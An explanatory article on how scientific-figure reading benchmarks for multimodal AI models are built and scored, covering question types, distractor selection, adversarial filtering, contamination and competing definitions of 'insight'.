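# Testing AI models on scientific figures: question types, insight questions and the spread of scores

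## What a figure-reading test measures

A figure-reading test is a set of questions with known answers about figures from scientific papers. Researchers use these tests to measure how well multimodal models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can work with evidence that papers present as pictures. An item is one question about one figure, together with its reference answer. A model's accuracy is the percentage of items it answers correctly. Many tests also group items into categories, such as questions about labels or trends, with a separate accuracy for each.

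### Scientific figures and why models need to read them

The most familiar scientific figures are plots, such as line charts, bar charts, scatter plots, heatmaps and spectra, which show numbers as positions, lengths or colours. Micrographs are microscope images of cells, materials or surfaces. Schematic diagrams explain an apparatus, a chemical reaction or the design of a computer program, and usually contain no measurements. Many published figures combine several of these as lettered panels. For example, panel (a) might show a sample under the microscope and panel (b) a measurement on the same sample.

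Tests cover different parts of this range. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) built CharXiv, a widely used test, from charts in research preprints. They define a chart as any figure that visually illustrates data, which excludes the diagrams, illustrations and photographs that made up most of their source material. *Diagram-MMU* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests only diagrams, about 3,700 of them. *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,951 figures from a single field, the deposition and etching of very thin films. Even in this one field, the annotators needed 49 figure categories. A high score on CharXiv is therefore a poor guide to how well a model reads micrographs.

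A model that helps with research needs to read figures as well as text. D'Souza and colleagues point out that figures are often the primary record of the evidence behind a claim. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a caption may leave out relevant observations and the main text may discuss only a selected part of the figure. The underlying numbers are often missing too. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that only 10,540 of 37,635 biology preprints with supplementary files included a machine-readable table. An AI agent asked for the same plotted values got 97.4% right from the source tables and 90.0% right from the figures, and working from the tables cost 72% less.

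Checking a paper for errors also depends on reading its figures. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) covers 31 manuscripts in which human reviewers had found a contradiction between a figure and the text. Models reviewing only the text never diagnosed contradictions that were visible only in the figure. Models that were given the page images and told which figure to check diagnosed them in 15.8% of reviews. Across 1,445 open-ended reviews without such help, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure and 3.3% identified what was wrong with it.

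Most figure-reading tests give the model both the figure and the question, so they measure reading and interpretation but not the search for the right figure. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a set of biology research tasks, gave models the figure as an image, the whole paper as a PDF, or neither, in which case they had to find the paper first. Scores were highest with the image, lower with the PDF, and lowest when models had to find the paper.

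### One item from figure to score

CharXiv's public portion has 1,000 charts, each with four "descriptive" questions about basic elements and one "reasoning" question. One descriptive question is "What is the label of the y-axis?" For one chart, the reference answer is "PPL (10^2)". PPL usually stands for perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text.

The Stanford AIMS Lab has published the marks of 37 models on every item, with sample replies for a few. On this item, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus replied "PPL (10^2)". Reka Edge replied "PPL (102)", losing the superscript, and SPHINX V2 replied "PP (10^2)", losing a letter. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it 1 or 0, with no partial credit. Reka Edge's reply therefore got 0, the same as a blank. 57% of the models got the item right. The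 marks contain some error. On another axis-label item, with the reference answer "Yield", the judge marked the reply "yield" correct for Claude 3 Opus and incorrect for Phi-3-Vision.

Averaging the marks gives the accuracy. GPT-4o answered 84.45% of the 4,000 descriptive questions correctly and 47.1% of the 1,000 reasoning questions. Over all 5,000 items its accuracy is

(0.8445 × 4,000 + 0.471 × 1,000) / 5,000 = 76.98%.

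The overall score is much closer to the descriptive score because there are four descriptive questions for every reasoning question. With equal numbers of each, it would be 65.8%. An overall score therefore depends on the mix of questions the test's builders chose, which is one reason to look at each category separately.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best models now score much higher on CharXiv. The data company Mercor lists four recent models with scores between 92.1% and 94.6%.

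### Lookup, inference and insight questions

The axis-label item is a lookup question, which a model can answer by finding and reporting something shown in the figure, such as a label or a value. An inference question requires the model to combine or compare several things shown, or calculate from them. CharXiv includes this inference question about one of the experimental settings in a chart: "Which model shows a greater decline in accuracy from Session 1 to Session 9?"

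To answer this question, a model has to find the part of the chart for the right setting and use the legend to match each line to its method. It then reads each line at both sessions, subtracts, and compares the differences. The line that ends lowest may be the wrong choice because it may also have started low. The reference answer is "Joint-CNN". Reka Edge and Reka Flash each named a different method, and only 27% of the 37 models got the item right. One pair of items is too few to draw general conclusions about lookup and inference, but in this pair the inference question has many more steps at which a model can make a mistake.

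An insight question asks what a figure means or which finding in it matters, beyond what is directly shown. For example, an invented plot might show two image classifiers learning new categories over nine sessions and gradually forgetting the old ones. The new method falls from 80% accuracy to 50%, and the old one from 70% to 40%. A lookup question might ask for the new method's accuracy in Session 9, and an inference question might ask which method lost more accuracy. An insight question might ask whether the figure supports the claim that the new method reduces forgetting. It doesn't, because both methods lost 30 points and the new method ended with the same 10-point lead it had at the start. Answering this question takes the same readings and subtraction as the inference question, plus an understanding of what the experiment was meant to find out.

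Some insight questions also require specialist knowledge. D'Souza and colleagues describe a question about what suggests disorder in thin films of lead iodide. The reference answer points to two broad peaks in the X-ray measurements, 13 and 9 degrees wide at half their height. Anyone who can read a plot can estimate those widths, but explaining why they matter requires knowing that broad peaks can mean poorly aligned crystals.

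People find this step hard too. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), eight of ten readers of scientific papers named the complexity of figures as a major difficulty. They struggled both to decode figures and to see the specific point of each one. One reader said that figures "cannot be read alone because the prose indicates why they matter". This is a problem for insight questions, because it may not be possible to work out a figure's point from the figure alone.

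D'Souza and colleagues describe figure comprehension as a progression from seeing to reading, understanding, reasoning and justifying an answer. On this view, an insight question tests the earlier steps as well as the later ones, so a model that mixes up two lines in the legend will probably answer wrongly, however well it reasons.

### How an image reaches the model

A multimodal model receives a chart as an image, not as a set of named axes and lines. Software first cuts the image into small square patches. A vision encoder, a neural network for processing images, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a component called a projector converts these lists into the form in which the language model handles pieces of text. The language model then processes the patches and the words of the question together and writes an answer. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*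 (2026) describes this combination of encoder, projector and language model as typical of current systems. According to *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026), the layout of the patches survives only approximately. This matters for plots because the exact position of a mark shows its value.

Anthropic's Claude models divide an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels, according to *Vision*, the company's developer guide to image input, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes up 36 × 36 = 1,296 patches. Recent Claude models accept at most 4,784 patches and 2,576 pixels on the longer side. The service shrinks anything larger, which can make text less legible. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and has its own rules for resizing. It also warns that its models may struggle with graphs in which colours or line styles (solid, dashed or dotted) vary, and many scientific plots use these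 differences to tell conditions apart.

Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured how shrinking an image affects a model's ability to read text in it. They printed random five-character codes in ten sizes on plain backgrounds and recorded the letter height at which a model read half the codes correctly. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, that height was 4.2 pixels on a background 1,024 pixels wide and 12.0 pixels on one 8,000 pixels wide, which the service shrinks before the model sees it.

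Reading a marked code on an empty background is one of the easiest reading tasks. Models need more pixels to answer a question using text than to recognize the text. In *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognized 86% of the text when characters were 15 pixels tall, but answered 64% of the questions that depended on it. It needed characters 24 pixels tall to answer 81%.

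Test builders shrink figures as well. Wang and colleagues resized every CharXiv chart to 1,024 pixels on its longer side. If such a chart has four panels in a row, each panel, including its axis labels, tick marks and legend, is at most 256 pixels wide, or about nine of Claude's patches. The builders did remove charts that were blurry or not clearly labelled. More pixels do not always help. In *Simple o3* (2025), a model scored 1.7% higher on CharXiv with medium-resolution images than with high-resolution ones, perhaps because the extra patches made it harder to focus on the relevant region. Still, when two models differ on a question about a small label, part of the difference may come from how each system prepares the image.

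### Spread

Spread is how much the scores in one category differ between models or between people. The table below gives invented scores for three models in two categories.

| | Lookup questions | Insight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 34% |
| Model B | 80% | 30% |
| Model C | 65% | 26% |
| Average | 80% | 30% |
| Range | 30 points | 8 points |
| Standard deviation | 15 points | 4 points |

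The range is the highest score minus the lowest. It depends on two models only, and adding more models to a comparison can widen it but never narrow it. The standard deviation uses every score. For n models with scores x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, it is

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ).

For the lookup column the differences from the average are 15, 0 and −15, so s = √(450 / 2) = 15.

The lookup questions in this table separate the models clearly, while the much harder insight questions barely separate them. A low average score in a category is therefore no evidence that the category distinguishes strong models from weak ones. The spread would be larger on insight questions if the three models scored 97%, 95% and 93% on lookup questions and 70%, 45% and 20% on insight questions, which would give ranges of 4 and 50 points.

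An average near either end of the scale limits how far apart the scores can be. If three models average 95%, their scores can differ by at most 15 points (100%, 100% and 85%), while an average of 50% allows a difference of up to 100 points.

Questions that only ask a model to read a figure can spread scores widely. Those written by Zhang and colleagues ask for a single plotted value and count an answer within 5% as correct. Sixteen models released by mid-to-late 2026 scored from 28.6% to 87.5% on them, a range of almost 59 points. Whether insight questions spread scores more than lookup questions has to be measured, and some results point against it. The expectation that they do rests on the assumption that nearly every capable model can copy an axis label, while only the best can say what an experiment means.

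Even where insight questions produce a wider spread of scores, the difference may not lie in scientific reasoning. A model may fail an insight question because it misread a label, or answer correctly without understanding the figure. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 15 models, between 8% and 57% of correct answers came with an explicit factual error about the evidence.

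## Collecting figures and writing questions

To build a figure-reading test, researchers choose figures, write questions about them, add wrong options if the test is multiple choice, and discard faulty or too-easy items. Each step can change how far apart the same models score. CharXiv is a good example because its builders documented most of their decisions and wrote its two types of question in different ways.

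### Choosing the figures

Wang and colleagues extracted figures from the source files of preprints in eight subjects, posted between January 2020 and September 2023. An image encoder turned each figure into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. They kept figures whose embeddings had a cosine similarity (a measure of likeness with a maximum of 1) of at least 0.65 to the average embedding of charts in older tests.

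Graduate students then picked one chart from every ten candidates, choosing one that looked different from their earlier picks. Each of the 32 combinations of subject and year had 750 candidates, so this gave 75 charts per combination, or 2,400 in total. Removing near-duplicates and charts that were blurry or poorly labelled left 2,323.

The software tended to pick charts that resembled those in older tests, while the students tended to pick unusual ones. Removing unclear charts probably narrows the spread of scores on lookup questions, because part of that spread comes from how well each model reads small or smudged labels.

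The choice of subjects also affects how far apart models score. In the 2024 results, GPT-4V and InternVL Chat V1.5, then the best model with public weights, both answered 39% of the reasoning questions about mathematics charts correctly. On physics charts, GPT-4V got 52% and InternVL 30%. Each subject has only about 125 charts, though, so smaller differences between subjects could easily be chance.

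### Templates and free writing

CharXiv's descriptive questions come from 19 fixed templates. Seven ask for text or numbers printed on the chart: the title, the axis labels, and the first and last labelled ticks on each axis. Others ask how many lines there are, whether any lines cross, or how many labelled ticks there are in total. Each template has instructions for awkward cases. For example, if a plot has a y-axis on both sides, the model should give the label on the left. If a chart has several panels, the question begins with the position of the panel it is about.

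For each chart, an annotator saw 18 of the templates in random order, with draft answers from a GPT model. The remaining template asks for the number of panels, which the builders had already recorded. The annotator took the first three questions that could be answered from the chart and the first one that could not. The correct reply to an unanswerable question, such as one about the legend on a chart that has none, is "Not Applicable".

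A quarter of the descriptive score therefore depends on recognizing when a question can't be answered from the figure. IDEFICS 2 Chatty, an open model from 2024, got nearly 90% of the unanswerable questions about titles and axis labels wrong, but correctly identified more than 90% of those about line crossings and legends as unanswerable. Part of the spread in scores on these lookup questions comes from how readily models respond that there is no answer.

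Annotators wrote one reasoning question per chart. They saw ten sample questions and answers from GPT-4V, and could use one, modify one or write their own. The answer had to be unambiguous and belong to one of four types: text in the chart, a short phrase that need not appear in it, a number written on the chart, or a number that the reader has to work out. This produced 2,323 different reasoning questions, compared with 19 descriptive ones.

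Each descriptive template appears about 490 times on average, so a category built from a few templates tests a few skills repeatedly. A model that lacks one of these skills fails nearly every question that needs it. In an extreme case, 20 of the 24 models in the 2024 results scored below 10% on the template that asks for the total number of labelled ticks, while GPT-4o scored 60%.

With varied questions, a model's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. Suppose that a category tests K skills equally often, and that models' scores on each skill vary independently with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of their category scores is then

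s = σ / √K.

If σ is 20 points, a category that tests one skill has a standard deviation of 20 points, and a category that tests four has a standard deviation of 10. Real skills are correlated, because a model that is good at one tends to be good at others, so the spread narrows less than this. Even so, one category can have a wider spread than another just because its builders used templates.

Wang and colleagues also required that the reasoning questions be answerable without specialist knowledge, the caption or the surrounding text. This requirement and the need for one definite answer together rule out most insight questions. CharXiv can show whether inference questions produce a wider spread of scores than lookup questions, but it provides little evidence about insight.

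### Questions drafted by models

CharXiv's annotators could ignore the drafts they saw, but in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), models did most of the writing. GPT-4o received each figure with its chart type and an expert's annotation, and drafted three questions in each of four categories: counting, computation, comparison and pattern analysis. A second model, Mistral Large 3, rejected any draft that was ambiguous, too easy, in the wrong category, or not answerable from the image. The builders then kept one question per category for each figure, preferring harder ones, for a total of 1,000 questions about 250 figures. GPT-4o also wrote unanswerable questions that are subtler than CharXiv's. They sound like something an analyst would naturally ask next, such as the sample size, but the chart does not contain the answer.

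Letting a model draft the questions may limit their difficulty, because the model has to be able to work out a reference answer for each one. The strongest models could then all score near 100%.

A model may also have an advantage on a test it wrote. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote a set of texts, and all three models translated every set. When the writer of a set also graded the translations, each model ranked itself first. When an independent program did the grading, a model still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the others'. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to each model writing repetitive texts in its own style. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models favour themselves when they write test questions, and traced this to several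 causes.

Both results come from text tasks. The translations involved languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models' writing was especially repetitive, so the advantage may be smaller for English questions about figures. The results are still a reason to check whether the top model in a category also wrote that category's questions.

### Wrong options and adversarial filtering

A multiple-choice question also needs distractors, the wrong options. *SciFIBench* (Roberts, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,000 multiple-choice items, built without writing any questions. The model must match a figure to one of five captions, or a caption to one of five figures. The published caption determines which option is correct, so the difficulty depends largely on how similar the distractors are to the correct option.

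Roberts and colleagues found similar distractors through adversarial filtering, which means using a model to select options or items that models will find hard. For the computer-science half of the test, they worked as follows:

1. They took about 94,000 figures with one-sentence captions and removed duplicates.
2. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, turned each figure and each caption into an embedding. Joining the two embeddings gave 2,048 numbers for each figure-caption pair.
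3. For each pair q, they searched for its nearest neighbours, the pairs x with the smallest distance ‖q − x‖ = √( Σ(qᵢ − xᵢ)² ).
4. They dropped neighbours that were almost identical to q, because these could make two options correct.
5. The captions or figures of the nearest remaining neighbours became the distractors.
6. They sorted the questions by the average distance between the right answer and the distractors, and checked the hardest ones in each category by hand.

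The hand check removed questions that even an expert could not answer, such as those whose captions referred only to "Config. 1". Roberts and colleagues estimate that 20–25% of the unchecked questions were faulty, compared with at most a few percent of the checked ones. They note that the check may have favoured questions that are easy for people.

They also tested 28 models on the computer-science figures, using randomly chosen captions as distractors. Random guessing would score 20%. The averages and ranges below come from the models' scores, which are now mainly of historical interest.

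| | Random distractors | Nearest-neighbour distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 9 closed models, average | 95.1% | 64.8% |
| 9 closed models, range | 13.2 points | 22.8 points |
| 19 open models, average | 54.7% | 30.9% |
| 19 open models, range | 61.6 points | 30.4 points |

Harder distractors spread out the scores of the closed models, which were stronger and had almost reached the ceiling with random distractors. They also moved the open models' scores towards the guessing level and halved their range. If a test uses carefully chosen distractors for its insight questions and random ones for its lookup questions, a comparison of the two spreads is partly a comparison of distractors.

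CLIP's score fell from 92.4% with random distractors to 41.8% with distractors selected partly using CLIP. The drop does not seem specific to CLIP, because the scores of two other embedding models fell by similar amounts.

### Keeping the questions that models fail

Roberts and colleagues also prioritized questions that current models answered incorrectly, using GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision for the computer-science half and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the other half. This selection keeps a test from becoming too easy soon after release, but it has side effects, which researchers have measured mostly on text and coding tests.

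In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the items that a chosen model found easy and tested 18 models on the rest. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The models scored between 60% and 91% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, they all scored between about 35% and 45%, just above the guessing level of about 33%, so the spread shrank from 31 points to about 10. The order of the models also depended on which model had done the filtering.

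The filtered sets also contained an unusually large share of items on which human annotators had disagreed. A filter of this kind could therefore keep the insight questions with the most debatable answers. The risk is greater for insight questions because people are more likely to disagree about what a figure means than about the wording of its y-axis label.

Filtering also puts the models used for it at a disadvantage, as Li (2026) explains in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* Builders might keep a question only if fewer than half of a panel of models answer it correctly. When one model's answer determines whether the question passes, the builders remove the question if that model gets it right and keep it if the model gets it wrong.

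On a coding benchmark, voting on a panel lowered a model's score by 4.07 points in panels of eight and 0.39 points in panels of 96. Related models that had not voted also lost about 0.7 points when half of the panel came from their family. SciFIBench used only two models at a time, and its scores give mixed evidence that taking part lowers a model's score. Gemini Pro Vision scored 41 points lower with nearest-neighbour distractors than with random ones, the largest drop of any closed model. GPT-4V dropped 30 points, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative that had not taken part.

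Li also examined the questions that remained after MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, was filtered to make a harder version. On these questions, the 31 weakest models outside the panel scored between 24.2% and 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Filtering had removed nearly all the information about which of these models was better.

### Checking that a question needs its figure

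A question is also faulty if a model can answer it without the figure. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) describes a test of AI-generated scientific images whose builders removed such questions by "blind filtration". They gave GPT-5-nano, a small model, only the text of each question and discarded the questions it could solve. *DR Pixel* (2026), which draws its questions from whole papers, has a stricter condition for questions about figures. A text-only model must fail to answer them even after four rounds of searching the body of the paper.

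Questions that every model can guess add about the same amount to every score, so removing them usually makes real differences between models easier to see. How many questions the builders remove depends on the model they use to find them, because a stronger model may guess answers that a weaker one cannot.

Some forms of answer are much easier to guess than others. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to guess CharXiv's answers without seeing the charts. It got 4% of the reasoning questions right when the answer was text from the chart, but 39% when the answer was a short phrase that need not appear in the chart, such as "increasing". Insight questions often have short phrases like this as answers, so they need to be tested without the charts more than lookup questions do.

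*DR Pixel* also has a filter that is relevant to insight questions. A model that has seen only the paper's abstract judges whether a curious reader would plausibly ask each question. This rejects questions written by working backwards from a detail in the evidence, and it would probably reject most questions about tick labels.

### Deciding what text to include

CharXiv gives models the chart without its caption. This works because CharXiv avoids questions that need outside knowledge, such as which algorithm an acronym in the legend stands for. In SciFIBench, the caption is either the question or the answer.

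Deciding how much text to provide is harder for insight questions. Without a caption, the purpose of the experiment may be unclear, and the question then tests whether the model can infer it from knowledge of the field. With the caption or the whole paper, the model may find the conclusion in the text and never use the figure. A caption that states the finding would probably bring scores closer together, because current models read text well. With a caption that only defines the acronyms, the model would still need the figure for most of the answer. LABBench2's scores were higher with the image than with the whole PDF, so more text does not always make a question easier.

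### Synthetic figures with known answers

People who build a test from published figures usually have to read the answers off the figures, because the data are not available. Questions about printed labels and counts are therefore safer than questions about precise positions on a curve.

Roberts, Han and Albanie avoided this problem in *GRAB* by generating nearly all of their figures with plotting software. Their 3,284 questions cover 23 properties of graphs, including gradients, intercepts, correlations and the area under a curve. For some properties, the program chooses the answer first and then draws a graph to match, such as a line with a gradient of −3. For others, it generates the data at random and calculates the answer. The team then selected questions so that the answers were evenly distributed, so a model gains little by guessing a common value such as 0.

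Synthetic figures also let the builders control difficulty. Many of GRAB's questions ask for an average over all the lines or data series in a plot, and the program can draw as many as ten. Others ask about a function after a sequence of rotations, reflections and shifts. The accuracy of the better models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell as the number of added series or transformations rose from zero to three, and then stayed around 10%. Weaker models scored around 10% at every level. Because the models differed mainly on the simplest plots, the number of lines the builders chose to draw also affected the spread of scores.

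None of the 20 models correctly answered any of the 30 questions that asked for the equation of a function, so the spread of scores in that category was zero. Some models came close. The best overall score was 21.0%.

GRAB's figures are less realistic than published ones. To compensate, the builders drew the graphs by hand, placed them in screenshots or covered them with visual noise in about a third of the questions. The main test also leaves out questions about titles, legends and axis labels, so it cannot show whether harder questions spread scores more than lookup questions. It cannot test insight either, because its randomly generated lines don't come from experiments.

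### Figures that models have seen in training

Training-data contamination occurs when a model's training data include material from the test. CharXiv and SciFIBench both use figures from public papers, which models may have seen in training. SciFIBench is more exposed because the correct match between figure and caption is also public. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some of this material may have been in the training data, but expect little effect because training sets are so large.

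Contamination is hard for outsiders to rule out because companies often do not disclose their training data. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that most existing detection methods could not reliably distinguish open models deliberately trained on test items from clean ones. The paper also presents its own method, which alters the content of test items and works without information about which data leaked.

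As a simpler safeguard, CharXiv published the answers for 1,000 charts and kept those for the other 1,323 private. In the original 2024 results, GPT-4o got 47.1% of the reasoning questions right on the public charts and 47.0% on the private ones. If a newer model did much better on the public charts than on the private ones, leaked answers would be a likely explanation. However, Wang and colleagues recommend the public charts for routine testing, and testing on those alone doesn't allow this comparison.

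Training on similar questions can also give a model an advantage. Wang and colleagues took 174 questions from older chart tests, on which several open models matched or beat closed ones, and wrote new questions about the same charts. SPHINX V2, an open model, fell from 63.2% to 28.7%, while the closed models' scores changed little, leaving a large gap between the two groups. The open models had trained on data from these older tests, and Wang and colleagues think this made the original questions too familiar.

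Contamination may affect insight questions more than lookup questions. A paper's text usually states what its main figures show, but rarely mentions details such as the highest tick on the y-axis. A model trained on the paper could therefore answer the insight question without reading the figure and still fail the lookup question. This would widen the spread of scores on insight questions if only some models had trained on the paper, and narrow it if all of them had. New synthetic figures avoid the problem, and GRAB's code for generating more of them is public.

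## Sorting questions into categories, and what counts as insight

Test builders do not agree on how to sort questions about figures. CharXiv has two categories, descriptive and reasoning. *Decoding Scientific Experimental Images* (2026) has three levels: perception, understanding and reasoning. Several benchmarks have "insight" in their names but use the word differently. We therefore may not be able to infer much about one benchmark's insight questions from a wide spread of scores on another's.

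### Levels of graph reading

Education researchers sorted graph questions into levels long before AI models could read graphs. Monteiro and Ainley, in *Interpretation of Graphs*, list the three levels in Curcio's well-known scheme. Reading the data means reporting something the graph shows, such as a value. Reading between the data means comparing or combining values. Reading beyond the data means predicting or inferring something the graph does not show.

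These levels roughly match lookup, inference and insight questions, but the match is weakest at the highest level. In the invented plot of two image classifiers that gradually forget old categories, the lines stop at Session 9. A reader can predict the new method's accuracy in Session 10 by extending its line beyond the data, without understanding the purpose of the experiment. Deciding whether the plot supports the claim of reduced forgetting requires that understanding but no prediction.

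Whether a question depends on background knowledge can also vary between groups of readers. Curcio (1987), in *Comprehension of Mathematical Relationships Expressed in Graphs*, tested 204 fourth graders and 185 seventh graders on graph comprehension, reading, mathematics and prior knowledge. Knowledge of a graph's topic helped predict comprehension over and above reading and mathematics scores among the fourth graders, but not among the seventh graders.

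Some tests for AI models also sort questions into levels. Evans, Naiman and colleagues (2026), in *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, use four, from basic conceptual answers to interpretive and analytical understanding. They tested models on synthetic scientific figures with one or more panels. Accuracy fell as the questions became harder and as the number of panels and plotted elements grew. A question's level is therefore an imperfect guide to its difficulty, since a simple question about a crowded figure may be harder than an analytical question about a plain one.

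### What visualization researchers mean by insight

Many researchers who study data visualization regard insight as its main purpose. *Toward measuring visualization insight* (North, 2006) examines whether controlled experiments can measure insight. *Defining Insight for Visual Analytics* (Chang, Ziemkiewicz and colleagues, 2009) quotes North's description of insight as "complex, deep, qualitative, unexpected, and relevant".

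A year before North's article, *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, by Saraiya, North and Duca, used a much broader definition, counting every observation about the data as an insight. Thirty people with biology degrees explored data on gene activity, each using one of five visualization tools, and said aloud what they noticed. Noticing that one gene was highly active in one experiment counted as an insight, although in a figure-reading test it would only answer a lookup question.

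A biology expert who knew the data scored each observation from 1 to 5 for importance. Simple remarks about a gene got 1 or 2 points, insights about a particular process got 3, and insights that confirmed, contradicted or created a hypothesis got 4 or 5. The researchers also recorded whether each insight was correct and whether the participant had been looking for it.

Saraiya and colleagues chose this open-ended method because they thought predefined tasks had to be simple and search-like to allow definite scoring. Figure-reading tests have the same problem. A question also tells the model roughly what to look for, so it can't measure the model's ability to notice something unexpected.

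Cognitive scientists use "insight" more narrowly, for the moment when someone who is stuck suddenly sees the solution. One example from Chang and colleagues is finding a word that combines with "boot", "summer" and "ground" (the answer is "camp"). People report that the solution to such a puzzle came in a flash in about half of cases. Chang and colleagues call this spontaneous insight and distinguish it from knowledge-building insight, which adds to a person's understanding of the data. Scores based only on final answers cannot separate the two.

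Researchers still had no agreed definition of insight in 2023. In *What Exactly is an Insight?*, Battle and Ottley reviewed 41 papers and found four main definitions. The examples in this table apply each definition to the invented classifier plot.

| Definition of an insight | Example |
|---|---|
| Anything a user says about the data | "The new method's line is higher." |
| A fact about the data | Both methods lose 30 points between Sessions 1 and 9. |
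| A hypothesis | The new method leads because it learned the first categories better. |
| A link between a finding and other knowledge | The plot does not support the claim that the new method reduces forgetting. |

Facts about the data are the easiest to test, because software can calculate them. However, Battle and Ottley point out that a correlation is only meaningful if it represents a relationship that matters in the real world. The last definition is the closest to what insight questions test. Battle and Ottley consider it the most comprehensive, but say that researchers lack formal ways to represent the knowledge people bring to the data.

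### "Insight discovery" in tables of data

In some AI research, "insight discovery" means exploring a table of data and reporting what is worth knowing. Sahu, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *InsightBench*, built a test of this skill from 100 synthetic business datasets with 500 rows each. They planted findings in the data for AI agents to discover. One dataset contains reports of technical incidents, such as broken printers, and sets the time taken to resolve each one by the formula

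time to resolution = 1 + slope × (date opened − start date).

A positive slope means that later incidents take longer to resolve. The agent receives a description of the table's columns and a general goal. It has to decide what to ask, write code to find the answers and summarize the results. An LLM judge then compares its findings with the reference insights (475 in total).

A planted trend like this is much easier to find in a published figure, where the rise is already plotted. An agent working from the table has to choose the right two columns and then plot them or fit a line. Much of the work in InsightBench is choosing what to look at, and whoever drew a published figure has already made that choice. Scores on this kind of insight discovery are therefore weak evidence about how well models interpret figures.

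Sahu and colleagues sort insights into four types: descriptive (what happened), diagnostic (why it happened), predictive (what will probably happen next) and prescriptive (what to do about it). The word "descriptive" has different meanings in different benchmarks, which can mislead anyone comparing them. In CharXiv, descriptive questions are about basic elements of a chart. In *SpecVQA* (2026), a test on scientific spectra, descriptive questions are the lowest level and make up 2,080 of the 3,100 questions. In InsightBench, a descriptive finding is a type of insight.

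Zhu, Song and colleagues (*InsightEval*, 2025) examined a sample of 50 items from InsightBench and found vague goals, duplicate insights, questions about columns that did not exist, and reference insights in which the data were wrongly judged insufficient. Some questions had types outside the four-part scheme, such as "time series". Zhu and colleagues built a revised test with ten insights for each of 100 tables and added two question types, evaluative and exploratory.

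Their main score combines recall and precision. Recall, R, measures how well the agent's findings cover the reference insights. Precision, P, measures how closely the findings it reports match them. The combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The results below are for three models from 2024 and early 2025, each tested alone and inside AgentPoirot, a program that makes a model generate and answer several rounds of questions.

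| | Model alone | With AgentPoirot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.345 | 0.539 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.348 | 0.521 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.338 | 0.587 |
| Range | 0.010 | 0.066 |

AgentPoirot raised every model's score by at least 0.17, far more than the models differed from one another. Three models are too few for a general conclusion, but these results show that an insight task does not always produce a wide spread of scores, and that the software around a model can affect the spread.

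Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people value insights differently and that any list of reference insights is incomplete, so an agent may report something true and useful that no annotator thought of. When a finding did not match a reference insight well enough, they still gave credit if at least two of three language models judged it correct. They also note that many meaningful insights require knowledge that the table does not contain. Both problems also apply to figures.

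No scientific-figure test appears to have a category called "insight discovery", but some come close. Biology experts created the 1,042 questions about microscope images in *MicroVQA*. The questions involve analysing an experiment, developing a hypothesis or designing a further experiment, but they are multiple choice, so a model only has to recognize a good hypothesis, not think of one. *ChartFI* (2026) rates how insightful models' descriptions of charts are, but it has no separate questions that could be sorted into lookup and insight.

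### Questions that a figure raises but does not answer

Another near match is the linguistic concept of a "question under discussion" (QUD), an implicit question that a text raises or answers. *Multimodal QUD* (Wu, Rudman and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to figures. For example, a reader who sees two accuracy curves move apart in a paper's figure may wonder why, and the paper's text may give the reason.

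Wu and colleagues collected 1,250 questions about 243 figures from 56 papers in language processing, machine learning and astronomy. GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers from the paper's title and abstract, the figure and its caption, and the paragraphs that refer to the figure. Seventeen researchers then labelled 708 questions about figures in their own papers, and GPT-5-mini labelled the other 542.

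A question counts as a multimodal QUD if it meets three conditions:

- The figure is useful for answering it.
- The figure and caption alone do not answer it.
- The reference answer is correct.

Of the 708 questions that the papers' authors labelled, 225 (32%) met all three conditions. The most common problem was that the figure and caption were enough to answer the question. This was true of 350 questions, even though GPT-4o had been told to draft questions with answers in the paper's text. The authors judged the figure not useful for 62 questions and the answer unacceptable for 106.

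Each question also has one of six types.

| Type | Typical question | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Why does X occur? | 295 |
| Comparison | How do X and Y differ? | 233 |
| Extent | How much? | 227 |
| Consequence | What happens when X occurs? | 192 |
| Concept | What does X represent? | 160 |
| Procedural | How does X work? | 143 |

In the authors' labels, comparison and extent questions were answerable from the figure alone more often than the other four types. Cause questions had the largest gap, 62 percentage points, between how often the figure was useful and how often the figure and caption were enough to answer the question. A cause question typically starts from something visible, such as a sudden drop in a line, but needs an explanation from elsewhere.

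However, a question's type is only a rough guide to whether the figure is enough to answer it. Wu and colleagues stress that type does not determine this, so test builders can't put every "why" question in an insight category. GPT-4o also generated the questions, so the mix may differ from what readers would ask.

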